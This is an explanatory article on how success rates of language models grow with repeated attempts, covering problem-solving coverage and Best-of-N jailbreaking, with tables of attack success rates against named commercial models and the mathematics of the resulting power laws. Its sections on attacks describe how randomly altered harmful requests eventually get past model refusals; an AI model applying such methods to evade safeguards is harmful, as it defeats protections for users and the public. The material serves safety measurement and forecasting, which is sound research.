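# Power laws in repeated sampling: how the chance of a model output grows with the number of attempts, and how far it can be forecast

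## What is being measured when a model gets many attempts

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can get a different answer each time. A model may fail at a mathematics problem forty times and solve it on the forty-first, or refuse a harmful request many times and then comply. Repeated sampling means making many attempts at the same request and checking whether any of them succeeds.

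The temperature setting controls how random the choice of each piece is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely piece. This should remove chance, but *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), a study of repeated attempts to get harmful answers, found that the outputs of commercial models still varied because of rounding differences and the way providers spread a computation over many machines. At temperature 1 the variation is large. When the researchers took text prompts that had produced a harmful answer once and sent each one 100 more times, the prompts worked again only about 30% of the time.

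A rare output is more likely to appear as the number of attempts grows, and models get far more attempts in use than in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, and models in use at billions of queries a day. ChatGPT alone received about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to the United Nations University's summary of usage research, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that rate, an output with a one-in-a-million chance per message would appear about 2,500 times a day. A year later, OpenAI reported more than 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026).

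Those messages are mostly different requests, so nobody is making billions of attempts at the same one. But an attacker with a script can easily make thousands of attempts at a single request, and matching that for every request, model and defence would be too expensive for a tester. So the tester makes a smaller number of attempts per request, the *measurement budget* n, and tries to forecast what would happen at some larger number N.

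### Items, attempts and judges

An *item* is one entry in a test set, either a problem to solve or a harmful request. An *attempt* is one fresh output from the model on that item, and the work involved depends on the task. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem. An attempt at a mathematics question was one written solution, while an attempt at fixing a bug in real software was a whole session in which the model browsed and edited the code over many turns.

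The *judge* decides whether an attempt succeeded. Some judges are programs that can hardly be wrong about what they check, such as proof checkers. Others apply criteria that are open to interpretation. Hughes and colleagues had a language model grade each answer for harmfulness, then reviewed by hand every answer it flagged. They counted an answer as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete. Under a stricter rule, they would have counted fewer successes among the same outputs.

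The *single-attempt success rate*, p, is the probability that one attempt on a given item succeeds. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe an attack attempt as three steps, each of which can involve chance: an attacker produces a prompt, the model produces a response, and a judge returns 1 or 0. Under this description, p depends on the item, the attacker, the model and the judge, and may change if any of them is replaced.

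The *success rate at N* is the expected share of items with at least one success in N attempts, and the *failure rate at N* is one minus the success rate. The success rate is also called coverage or pass@k when the items are problems, where k is the number of attempts, and the attack success rate (ASR@N) when they are attacks.

Expected coverage equals pass@k averaged over items, although coverage is a share of items and pass@k starts from a probability for each item. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof. Each item scores 1 if any of its N attempts succeeds and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is its probability of at least one success. The expected average score is therefore the average of those probabilities. If three items have probabilities of 99%, 63% and 12% after N attempts, the success rate at N is 58%,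 although any actual run would solve none, one, two or all three. Schaeffer and colleagues prefer "average success rate" to "coverage" because each item has a probability of being solved in N attempts, rather than being simply solvable or unsolvable.

A high success rate at N attempts means that at least one of the N outputs is probably a success, but not that anyone can tell which one. On one set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues found that a small Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the best of their methods for picking a final answer without knowing the solution improved only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

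### One item, N attempts

Each attempt on an item fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all N fail is the product of N such factors, (1 − p)^N. The only alternative is at least one success, so for one item:

success rate at N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% in 10 attempts, 63% in 100, and 99.3% in 500. One hundred attempts yield one success on average, but some runs of 100 have two or more, and about 37% have none.

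The failure rate here decays exponentially, halving with every 69 further attempts. For any small p, about 1/p attempts bring the success rate to 63%, so an item with p = 0.0001 needs 10,000 attempts to reach the success rate that the first item reached in 100.

If p is above zero, the formula approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. Brown and colleagues make the same point about whole models, noting that a model that assigns some probability to every possible text would solve every problem given unlimited samples. It is therefore more useful to measure how quickly the success rate rises with the number of attempts. If p is exactly zero for some items, the average over the test set levels off below 100%, at a *plateau*.

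The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it does not cover a procedure that adjusts the next prompt in response to the model's earlier refusals. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026), which uses a model from the physics of glasses to describe repeated attacks, excludes such iterative procedures for the same reason.

### The same prompt again, or a new version of it

A tester can make a new attempt by sending the same prompt again, so that only the model's sampling varies, or by first making a small random change to the prompt, so that the input varies as well. Brown and colleagues sent the same prompt each time. Hughes and colleagues mainly varied the prompt, and used plain resampling as a baseline.

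With random changes, each version of the prompt has its own chance of success, and p for the item is the average over versions. If every attempt uses a newly drawn version, the attempts are independent and the formula holds with that average p. The formula fails if the tester draws one version and samples it repeatedly. Suppose half of all versions succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average p is again 0.01, and 100 attempts, each with a new version, produce at least one success with probability 63%. Sampling a single randomly drawn version 100 times does so with probability 43%. More samples cannot raise this above 50%, because half the time the tester draws a version that never succeeds.

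Biroli keeps the two counts apart, with N versions of the prompt and M samples of each. The success rate on one item is then

1 − [average over versions of (1 − p of that version)^M]^N

and the overall rate is the average of this over items. With M = 1 the bracket shrinks to 1 − p and the earlier formula returns. So "success after 1,000 attempts" is ambiguous until one knows how many different prompts those attempts used. In what follows N counts attempts with M = 1, or plain resampling of one fixed prompt, unless the text gives both counts.

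### The empirical law

The formula describes one item. Averaged over a whole test set, success rates often follow a different curve, which Brown and colleagues found for problem solving and Hughes and colleagues for attacks:

−log(success rate at N) ≈ a·N^(−b)

The logarithm is natural, and a and b are positive numbers fitted to the data. A success rate is at most 1, so its logarithm is negative or zero. The minus sign makes it a positive quantity that shrinks towards zero as success approaches 100%. Brown and colleagues wrote the same law without the minus signs, as log(c) ≈ a·k^b, where c is coverage. In that form a and b are both negative for a rising curve, so copying an exponent from one paper to another requires checking its sign.

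At N = 1 the right-hand side equals a, so the predicted success rate for a single attempt is e^(−a). This need not match the measured rate; Hughes and colleagues left the first five data points out of their fits. The exponent b determines how quickly −log(success) falls as attempts increase. Ten times as many attempts multiply it by 10^(−b), which is 0.40 for b = 0.395 and 0.32 for b = 0.492.

Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a and b to data from Hughes and colleagues' text attacks on several 2024 models. The last three columns below come from putting these fitted values into the law.

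| Model | a | b | Law at N = 1 | Law at N = 100 | Law at N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.639 | 0.395 | 2.6% | 55% | 91% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 3.637 | 0.492 | 2.6% | 69% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.436 | 0.312 | 3.2% | 44% | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 6.158 | 0.303 | 0.2% | 22% | 69% |

The two GPT-4o models have almost the same a, so the law gives them nearly the same starting point, and the smaller model moves ahead with more attempts because its b is larger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash have nearly the same b but very different a. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Hughes and colleagues measured 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, and the fitted law overestimates both by three or four percentage points. That is a decent fit for a curve with two parameters, but it was fitted to existing data and is not a forecast. Biroli argues that b is not constant and drifts as N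 grows.

### Reading the plot

Taking the logarithm of both sides of the law gives

log(−log(success rate at N)) ≈ log a − b·log N

This is the equation of a straight line, so a plot of log(−log(success)) against log N should have slope −b and height log a at N = 1. Lower points mean more success. Papers usually get the same picture by plotting −log(success) on logarithmic axes. Success is improving faster than the law predicts if the points bend downward, and more slowly if they flatten out.

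The vertical axis compresses low success rates and stretches high ones. A rise in success from 1% to 10% only halves −log(success), from 4.6 to 2.3, whereas a rise from 90% to 99% divides it by about ten. Points close to the line at small N can therefore still be wrong by a large factor in the success rate.

Many authors also treat −log(success rate) as if it were the failure rate, F. The two are close when F is small, because −log(1 − F) = F + F²/2 + F³/3 + … and the first term is then nearly the whole sum. At 99% success, −log(success rate) is 0.01005 and F is 0.01, and at 90% they are 0.105 and 0.1. The gap becomes large as the success rate falls, with values of 0.69 and 0.5 at 50%, and 2.3 and 0.9 at 10%.

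Feng and colleagues derive a power law for the failure rate and recover the law of Hughes and colleagues from it only when success is close to 100%. At lower success rates, if the failure rate or −log(success) follows a straight line on logarithmic axes, the other follows a curve. At 50% success, the slope of −log(success) is about 1.44 times the slope of the failure rate on these axes, so an exponent estimated in that range depends on which quantity the analyst plotted.

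### The puzzle

For a single item, −log(success) is close to (1 − p)^N when N is large, so it falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted this quantity for each of 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, and found the exponential fall they expected. But for most of the models, its average over the same items followed a power law.

Between 100 and 500 attempts, −log(success) for a single item with p = 0.01 falls nearly 70-fold, while under a power law with b = 0.4 it falls by a factor of 1.9. For the single item, the remaining failure halves with every fixed number of extra attempts. Under the power law, each halving requires multiplying the total number of attempts by a fixed factor, which is between five and six for b = 0.4. The average over the test set improves at the slower rate even though every item in it improves at the faster one. Since the items differ only in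 p, this must be due to how p varies across items.

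## The measured curves for problem solving and for attacks

Most of the evidence for the power law comes from two 2024 experiments, one by Brown and colleagues on mathematics and programming problems and one by Hughes and colleagues on harmful requests. Both teams fitted the same kind of equation, which OpenAI had used earlier for a different purpose.

### Where the equation came from

Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI wanted to predict how well it would write code. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the test set was HumanEval, a collection of short Python problems with automatic tests. OpenAI estimated p for each problem on several smaller models, averaged log p over the problems, and fitted

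−(average of log p) ≈ α·C^(−κ)

where C is the amount of computation used in training, and α and κ are positive constants. The smaller models had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the group that OpenAI plotted and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

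This method is difficult to apply to hard problems because log p approaches minus infinity as p approaches zero. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of samples.

Brown and colleagues kept OpenAI's function but changed both axes. They replaced training compute with the number of attempts, and they took the log of the average success rate, whereas OpenAI had averaged the logs. If one problem has a success rate of 90% and another 0.1%, OpenAI's quantity is 3.5 and Brown and colleagues' is 0.8. If the second problem has a success rate of zero, OpenAI's quantity becomes infinite and the other hardly changes, which makes coverage much easier to plot for a test set with unsolved problems. But the success of OpenAI's forecast is not evidence for a law in the number of attempts, and Brown and colleagues chose the function by analogy rather than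 deriving it.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) later combined the two kinds of curve in one dataset. It plots −log(pass@k) against training compute for partly and fully trained versions of Pythia, a family of small research models, with the number of attempts k ranging up to 10,000. On grade-school mathematics with one attempt, the best fit was a power law plus a constant of about 2, which would keep success below roughly 14% however much compute went into training. By about 100 attempts the constant had fallen to zero. The exponent on training compute rose from 0.12 at one attempt to 0.375 at 10,000, so −log(pass@k) fell faster with extra training when the model had more attempts.

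### Up to 10,000 attempts at each problem

Brown and colleagues used five test sets. They drew 128 problems at random from each of GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and MATH, which contains harder ones. MiniF2F-MATH requires 130 formal proofs in the language Lean, whose proof checker accepts or rejects each one. CodeContests supplied 140 competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite supplied 300 reported faults in real software, which a model must fix by editing the code.

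Meta's Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters each made 10,000 independent attempts at every problem in the first four sets. The researchers used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct for SWE-bench Lite because it needs longer inputs than the Llama models could take, and they stopped at 250 attempts per problem to limit the cost. They then repeated the MATH and CodeContests runs with other models, including Google's Gemma and eight sizes of Pythia.

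Coverage rose smoothly with the number of attempts on all five test sets. GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models available, beat the Llama and DeepSeek models on every set when each model had one attempt, but all three passed its single-attempt score when given more attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, the best single-attempt system of the time solved 43% of the problems, while DeepSeek, given 250 attempts at each problem, solved 56%.

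The last column below gives the exponent b the law would need to pass through both measured points. It is a rough guide to steepness, not a fit.

| Model and test set | Attempts | Coverage | b from the two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MATH | 100 → 10,000 | 82.9% → 98.44% | 0.54 |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 1 → 10,000 | 0.27% → 57% | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 1 → 250 | 15.9% → 56% | 0.21 |
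| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 1 → 10,000 | 0.02% → 7.1% | 0.13 |

Gemma-2B has the largest gain, more than 300-fold, and the smallest exponent. Its 7.1% is 10 of the 140 problems. Going from almost none to 10 problems is a large ratio, but it lowers −log(success) only modestly, from 8.5 to 2.6.

To fit the law, Brown and colleagues took about 40 attempt counts evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and used a standard curve-fitting program to find the a and b that brought predicted coverage closest to measured coverage. Most curves fitted well. The clearest exception was Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH, where the measured curve differed visibly from the fitted one. Brown and colleagues described the laws as less exact than the ones for training and called the evidence early. They also released the model outputs, each marked correct or incorrect, so anyone can refit the curves.

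They also noticed that when coverage is plotted against the logarithm of the number of attempts, models from one family trace S-shaped curves that look alike except for a shift to the left or right. Because the axis is logarithmic, a shift means that one model needs a constant multiple of the other's attempts to reach any given coverage. In the law, the two models share b and differ in a.

The S shape also explains why people sometimes describe coverage as growing in proportion to log N. Under the power law, the curve is steepest where success is 37% and nearly straight around that point. It flattens as it nears 100%, so a straight line drawn through the middle eventually overshoots it.

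None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspected that Pythia's training data had contained too little code. No curve can be fitted, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and the result is weak evidence about larger numbers of attempts. If each problem had a one-in-a-million chance of being solved per attempt, there would still be a 99% chance that all 10,000 attempts at a given problem failed.

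A tiny Pythia model, with 160 million parameters, reached the right answer at least once on 57% of the MATH problems, but the judge compared only final answers, so a lucky guess counted as a success. Brown and colleagues read 105 successful solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to GSM8K problems and found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them, but that was a far stronger model on an easier test.

One GSM8K problem had a wrong answer in the dataset. It was the only problem that the 70-billion-parameter Llama never "solved" in 10,000 attempts, which kept its coverage just below 100%. The weaker 8-billion-parameter model sometimes gave the dataset's wrong answer and was marked correct. At high coverage, such an error can account for all of the remaining failures.

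The programming tests had faults too. For 34 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite problems, the same solution could pass on one run and fail on another. Brown and colleagues ran those tests 11 times and used the majority result, and the trend was the same when they removed the problems. In CodeContests, 35 of the 122 problems with known Python solutions had correct solutions that failed the tests. With thousands of attempts at such a problem, a model may eventually happen to produce the particular output that the tests require.

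### Why coverage is an upper bound

Someone who wants a single answer has to choose it from the N outputs. The choice can be right only if at least one output is right, so the share of problems answered correctly cannot exceed coverage. With a proof checker or a good set of tests, the two are equal, because the checker finds a correct output whenever there is one. Without a reliable check, the share answered correctly can be far below coverage, as it was for the small Llama model on MATH.

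Brown and colleagues tested three ways of choosing an answer from repeated attempts on GSM8K and MATH: picking the most common final answer, picking the answer scored highest by a separate model trained to rate solutions, and holding a vote weighted by those scores. All three stopped improving at around 100 attempts.

The plain vote fails when a wrong answer is more common than the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 1% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. In 1,000 attempts, it will almost certainly produce the correct answer at least once, but the expected counts are about 10 correct answers and 300 copies of the wrong one. More attempts make the vote more certain to pick the wrong answer. Most of the problems that large N adds to coverage are of this kind, since a problem with a common correct answer was already solved at small N.

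*More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) reports a related effect with a sampling method that favours outputs already likely under the model. The method raised the total probability of correct answers, and so raised pass@k. But it raised the probability of the most likely wrong answer even more, so the correct answer's margin over it shrank.

Selection does not always stall so early. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) gave the open model gpt-oss-120b up to 5,000 attempts at each part of the problems from an international programming olympiad, then chose which programs to submit within the contest's submission limit. The score kept rising with the number of attempts and reached gold-medal level at 5,000, but it was still lower than unlimited submissions would have earned.

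The gap is usually smaller for attacks, because an attacker can see whether the model refused, which is easier than checking a proof by eye. However, the attacker may not be able to tell whether the harmful information is accurate.

### Up to 10,000 attempts at each harmful request

Hughes and colleagues took their 159 requests from HarmBench, a public test set for attacks on language models. They presented each request as text, as an image containing the text, or as speech, and altered it randomly in a new way for each attempt. They allowed 10,000 attempts per request for text and 7,200 for images and speech. The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful answer at least once, after human review.

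| Model | Text, N = 50 | Text, N = 100 | Text, N = 1,000 | Text, N = 10,000 | Images, N = 7,200 | Speech, N = 7,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 54.5% | 64.1% | 85.1% | 94.9% | 67% | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.9% | 65.8% | 84.8% | 92.5% | 88% | – |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% | 49.4% | 74.4% | 88.7% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.5% | 41.2% | 62.7% | 78.0% | 33% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 12.4% | 18.4% | 41.6% | 63.5% | 46% | 71% |
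| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.7% | 11.1% | 29.6% | 49.7% | 25% | 59% |

A single request in its original wording succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The alterations contributed much of the later rise, since resending the original wording hundreds of times raised the success rate far less. The paper's text gives a success rate above 50% for every text model at 10,000 attempts. This is a slight overstatement for Gemini 1.5 Pro, where the attack succeeded on 79 of the 159 requests (49.7%).

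Hughes and colleagues also measured attack success rates of 94% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 52% on a Llama 3 model defended by circuit breaking, and 87% on DiVA, an open speech model. On Cygnet, a commercial system with several defences, the standard attack succeeded on 5% of requests, but the rate rose to 67% after the researchers adapted the setup to it. Any plausible increase in N would have raised the 5% rate by much less, and a curve measured with one attack procedure cannot be used to predict the effect of changing the procedure.

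For the GPT and Claude models, 53% to 71% of the requests that succeeded within 10,000 attempts did so within the first 100. For the two Gemini models the share was only 22% to 30%, so a test that stopped at 100 attempts would have missed most of the successful requests.

The attack on each request stopped at the first success, so each record is mainly the number of attempts needed. To turn these records into a smooth curve, Hughes and colleagues reshuffled them to simulate 100 runs and averaged the results. They then fitted a straight line to log(−log(average success rate)) against log N, using logarithmically spaced values of N so that the many points at large N would not dominate.

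Brown and colleagues instead fitted coverage directly, which minimizes errors in percentage points. The straight-line fit gives an error of one tenth in −log(success) the same weight whether success is 10% or 99%. The two methods can therefore give different exponents for the same data when the law is only approximately true.

Hughes and colleagues found that the slopes, and so b, were similar for many models, while the intercepts, and so a, were very different. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's measured success rates were 33.5%, 41.2% and 62.7% at 50, 100 and 1,000 attempts. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 35.2%, 41.6% and 63.5% at 500, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. Flash's curve is close to Sonnet's shifted by a factor of ten in attempts. Brown and colleagues saw the same pattern within model families.

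The similarity is only rough, though. The exponents in the earlier table for four of these models range from 0.303 to 0.492. Halving −log(success) takes about ten times as many attempts at the lower exponent and about four times as many at the higher one.

GPT-4o's measured curve bent slightly downward. The slope of −log(success) on logarithmic axes corresponds to b = 0.32 between 50 and 500 attempts, 0.38 between 100 and 1,000, and 0.39 between 1,000 and 10,000. The drift is small, but an extrapolation from the first few hundred attempts would have underestimated success at 10,000. When Hughes and colleagues forecast from 1,000 attempts, they also underestimated the models that ended with high success rates.

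Claude 3 Opus went the other way, falling from 0.40 between 100 and 1,000 attempts to 0.32 between 1,000 and 10,000. Hughes and colleagues attribute the flattening to their procedure. The attack on a request stopped when the automatic judge flagged an answer as harmful. If a human reviewer later overruled the judge, the request was counted as a failure, even though it had not used all 10,000 attempts. Some of these attacks would probably have succeeded with more attempts. The researchers give the same explanation for the flattening of the Llama model's curve.

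Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests for each model by the number of attempts each one took, and the rankings for most pairs of models had correlations of about 0.6 to 0.8. The ranking for the model with circuit breaking correlated less with the others, at 0.3 to 0.5. So the same requests seem to be hard for most models, and these requests determine the shape of the curve at large N.

### What newer models have added

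Both founding experiments used models that are now old. There is no known public curve over thousands of independent attempts for the frontier models of 2025 and 2026, on either problems or attacks. Newer measurements either cover far fewer attempts, use smaller models, or count something other than independent attempts.

On many older test sets, newer models produce too few failures to measure. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, gave three models up to 100 attempts at each of the 164 HumanEval problems. One was gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. It and Llama 3.3 70B both solved almost every problem within a few attempts, so the paper gives no exponent for either. For the third model, Llama 3.1 8B, the failure rate fell with an exponent of 0.34.

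*Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) found something similar with 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on competition mathematics. All of them levelled off at 93.3% on the 2024 AIME (28 of 30 problems) and at 99.2% on the hardest problems from MATH. One version reached 93.3% on AIME in 8 attempts, and the others needed two to four times as many. The two unsolved AIME problems are too few to distinguish a power law from a plateau.

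Harder problems leave more room for the solved share to grow, but they have been tested with few attempts. *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports 32 runs of GPT-5 at a medium reasoning setting on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The share of problems solved at least once grew more slowly than log N and appeared to level off below 50%. Including all of Epoch AI's recorded runs of other models raised that share to 57%.

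An apparent ceiling after 32 attempts could be a real plateau or the slow part of a curve with a small exponent. Either way, it is a limit of the model rather than of the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved about half of the benchmark's first three tiers and 38% of the hardest tier. The standard GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, also reached 38% on the hardest tier when Epoch counted the best of ten attempts.

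Studies of how training changes a model also tend to stop at hundreds of attempts per problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) took 256 samples per problem from models before and after training on automatically checked answers. It plotted success at 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 attempts because such training can raise success at one attempt while lowering it at 256.

For agents, which work through a task in many steps, the 250 attempts on SWE-bench Lite from 2024 still seem to be the longest public series. Meir and colleagues reused those samples as the agent data for their 2026 paper. One attempt by an agent can involve dozens of calls to a model, so a 10,000-attempt curve would be expensive.

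The longest newer attack curves come from Biroli, who made 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful requests on two small Qwen models from 2024. Each attempt added random noise to the model's internal representation of the request, with the strength set so that a typical attempt succeeded a few percent of the time. The height of the curve is therefore a poor measure of how safe the models are, but its shape is informative. The local exponent of the failure rate rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. It started low partly because a failure rate near 100% looks flat on logarithmic axes. The later rise is harder to reconcile with a single fixed exponent.

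The choice of judge strongly affected these curves. One automatic judge flagged 4.4% of the outputs as harmful, and a stricter one flagged 0.3%. In a blind check of outputs from the smaller model, human reviewers agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. Under the stricter labels, up to 43 of the 400 requests never succeeded.

Tests of current frontier models mostly use attackers that learn from each refusal. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), 247 of one such method's 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step, as did 364 of its 670 successes against Fable 5.1. The third step added far fewer. This resembles the early part of the curves from Hughes and colleagues, but the steps are not independent attempts, and there are too few of them to show what happens at large N.

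*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, gives both the share of individual attempts that succeeded in an automated attack search and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. Attempts rarely succeeded in any area, but at least one succeeded in most scenarios in areas such as cyberattacks and influence operations, and in fewer than half of the biological and chemical scenarios. The report calls the first figure the attack success rate, whereas Hughes and colleagues use that name for the second. Comparing the two papers' attack success rates directly would therefore make the newer model seem far more resistant than it is.

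## Why averaging over unequal items gives a power law

The average failure rate over a test set can follow a power law in the number of attempts, N, even when each item's failure rate falls exponentially. This happens because the average at large N depends almost entirely on the hardest items, and as N grows, it depends on increasingly hard ones.

Suppose half the items in a very large test set have p = 0.1, a quarter have p = 0.01, an eighth have p = 0.001, and so on. A hundred attempts solve nearly all the items with p = 0.1 but few of those with p = 0.001. Each tenfold increase in attempts solves nearly all of one more group, so the unsolved share halves: 33% after 100 attempts, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. Because it halves with every tenfold increase in N, the unsolved share of the whole set follows a power law with an exponent of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, although the unsolved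 share of any single group does not.

### The derivation

Real items don't come in neat groups, so the general argument uses a density f(p), which describes how the items' success rates are spread between 0 and 1. The failure rate at N is the average of (1 − p)^N over that spread:

failure rate at N = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp

Now suppose that close to zero the density looks like

f(p) ≈ C·p^(b−1)

for some positive constants C and b. If b is below 1, the density climbs without limit as p approaches zero. If b equals 1 it is flat, and if b is above 1 it sinks to zero. The share of items with p below some small x is (C/b)·x^b, which is finite in all three cases.

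Only small values of p matter when N is large. With 10,000 attempts, an item with p = 0.002 has about a two-in-a-billion chance of remaining unsolved, so the shape of f(p) above that point makes almost no difference. This justifies using the small-p form of the density in the integral.

The next step is to change the variable from p to z = pN, which is the expected number of successes on an item in N attempts. Then p = z/N and dp = dz/N, and the integral becomes

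failure rate at N ≈ ∫₀^N (1 − z/N)^N · C·(z/N)^(b−1) · dz/N

The powers of N can now come out in front. There is a factor N^(−(b−1)) from the density and a factor N^(−1) from dz/N, and their product is N^(−b):

failure rate at N ≈ C·N^(−b) · ∫₀^N (1 − z/N)^N z^(b−1) dz

As N grows, (1 − z/N)^N approaches e^(−z) and the upper limit goes to infinity. What remains is the integral of z^(b−1)·e^(−z) from zero to infinity. Mathematicians call this the gamma function, Γ(b). It is just a number once b is known: Γ(1) is 1, and Γ(0.5) is about 1.77. So

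failure rate at N ≈ C·Γ(b)·N^(−b)

Meir and colleagues use the same substitution. When success is close to 100%, −log(success) nearly equals the failure rate, so the constant a in the empirical law corresponds to C·Γ(b), and the exponent b is the same b that describes the density near zero.

After N attempts, items with p well above 1/N are nearly all solved and items with p well below 1/N are nearly all unsolved. The failure rate should therefore be close to the share of items with p below 1/N, which is (C/b)·N^(−b). This estimate is too high by a factor of 1/Γ(b+1), or at most 13% when b is between 0 and 1. A measured failure rate can also be used to estimate the share of items with p below 1/N. In the experiment by Hughes and colleagues, 10,000 text attacks on GPT-4o all failed for 11.3% of the requests, so roughly one request in eight had a success rate below one in 10,000.

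### A worked example

The Beta(0.5, 1) distribution has density 0.5·p^(−0.5), so C = 0.5 and b = 0.5. The average p is 1/3 and half the items have p above 1/4, so the test set seems easy. The table compares this test set with one in which every item has p = 1/3.

| Attempts N | Share unsolved, Beta(0.5, 1) | C·Γ(b)·N^(−b) | Share unsolved if every p = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.886 | 0.667 |
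| 10 | 0.270 | 0.280 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.0883 | 0.0886 | 2.5 × 10^(−18) |
| 10,000 | 0.00886 | 0.00886 | about 10^(−1761) |

The two test sets are indistinguishable after one attempt. After 100 attempts, 8.8% of the unequal items remain unsolved, and after 10,000 attempts, 0.9% do. With equal items, a test set would need about 10^17 or 10^18 items for us to expect even one to remain unsolved after 100 attempts.

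After 100 attempts, 84% of the failures come from the tenth of the items with p below 0.01. The items still unsolved at that point have an average p of about 0.005, and those still unsolved after 10,000 attempts have an average of about 0.00005. In general, the average p among items unsolved after N attempts is close to b/N. Each new attempt therefore solves a smaller fraction of the remaining items, so the average curve slows down even though no item's p changes.

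The example also shows why an average p is a poor basis for a forecast. For N above 1, the failure probability (1 − p)^N is a convex function of p, so its average over unequal items is higher than its value at the average p. Putting a test set's average p into the single-item formula therefore overestimates success, often by a large margin.

### The two theorems

Schaeffer and colleagues proved the connection in both directions. Their sufficiency theorem, which covers the derivation above, assumes that near zero f(p) equals C·p^(b−1) plus an error that is smaller by some positive power of p. Under this assumption, −log(success rate at N) divided by C·Γ(b)·N^(−b) approaches 1 as N grows. The shape of the distribution away from zero does not affect this limit.

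The necessity theorem is the converse. If −log(success rate at N) behaves like A·N^(−b) for large N, then under "mild regularity assumptions" the density must behave like (A/Γ(b))·p^(b−1) near p = 0.

Those assumptions exclude a block of items with p exactly zero, and densities that oscillate or spike wildly near zero. A block of zeros would make the failure rate level off, so a failure rate that follows the power law all the way down already rules it out. But the condition on oscillations excludes some plausible cases. The test set at the start of this section, with its groups at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, has no density, and its failure rate oscillates by a few percent around a power law as N passes from one group to the next. That oscillation is too small to detect with 159 items, so a measured curve that looks like a power law does not establish that the density is smooth.

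Schaeffer and colleagues require f(p) to be continuous on an interval that includes zero, but p^(b−1) is infinite at zero when b is below 1, as it is for all the exponents they fitted. They presumably meant continuity just above zero. An older result, Karamata's Tauberian theorem, avoids this problem by using the share of items with p below x instead of the density. If the failure rate behaves like A·N^(−b), that share must behave like A·x^b/Γ(b+1) as x shrinks.

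Schaeffer and colleagues also worked through several specific distributions. The Kumaraswamy distribution in the table has density αβ·p^(α−1)·(1 − p^α)^(β−1). It looks much like a Beta distribution, but its cumulative probabilities have a simple formula.

| Distribution of p | Failure rate at large N | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to m | 1/(m·N) | 1 |
| Beta(α, β) | Γ(α+β)/Γ(β) · N^(−α) | α |
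| Kumaraswamy(α, β) | αβ·Γ(α) · N^(−α) | α |
| Uniform from l to m, with l above 0 | proportional to (1 − l)^N / N | none, roughly exponential |
| Same p for every item | (1 − p)^N | none, exponential |

In the Beta and Kumaraswamy cases, α alone sets the exponent, and β only moves the curve up or down. The exponent is 1 for any continuous density that is positive and finite at zero. If every p is above some minimum l, the power law eventually disappears, however widely the items are spread above l. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) adds that a density can extend to p = 0 and still give no power law if it vanishes too quickly there.

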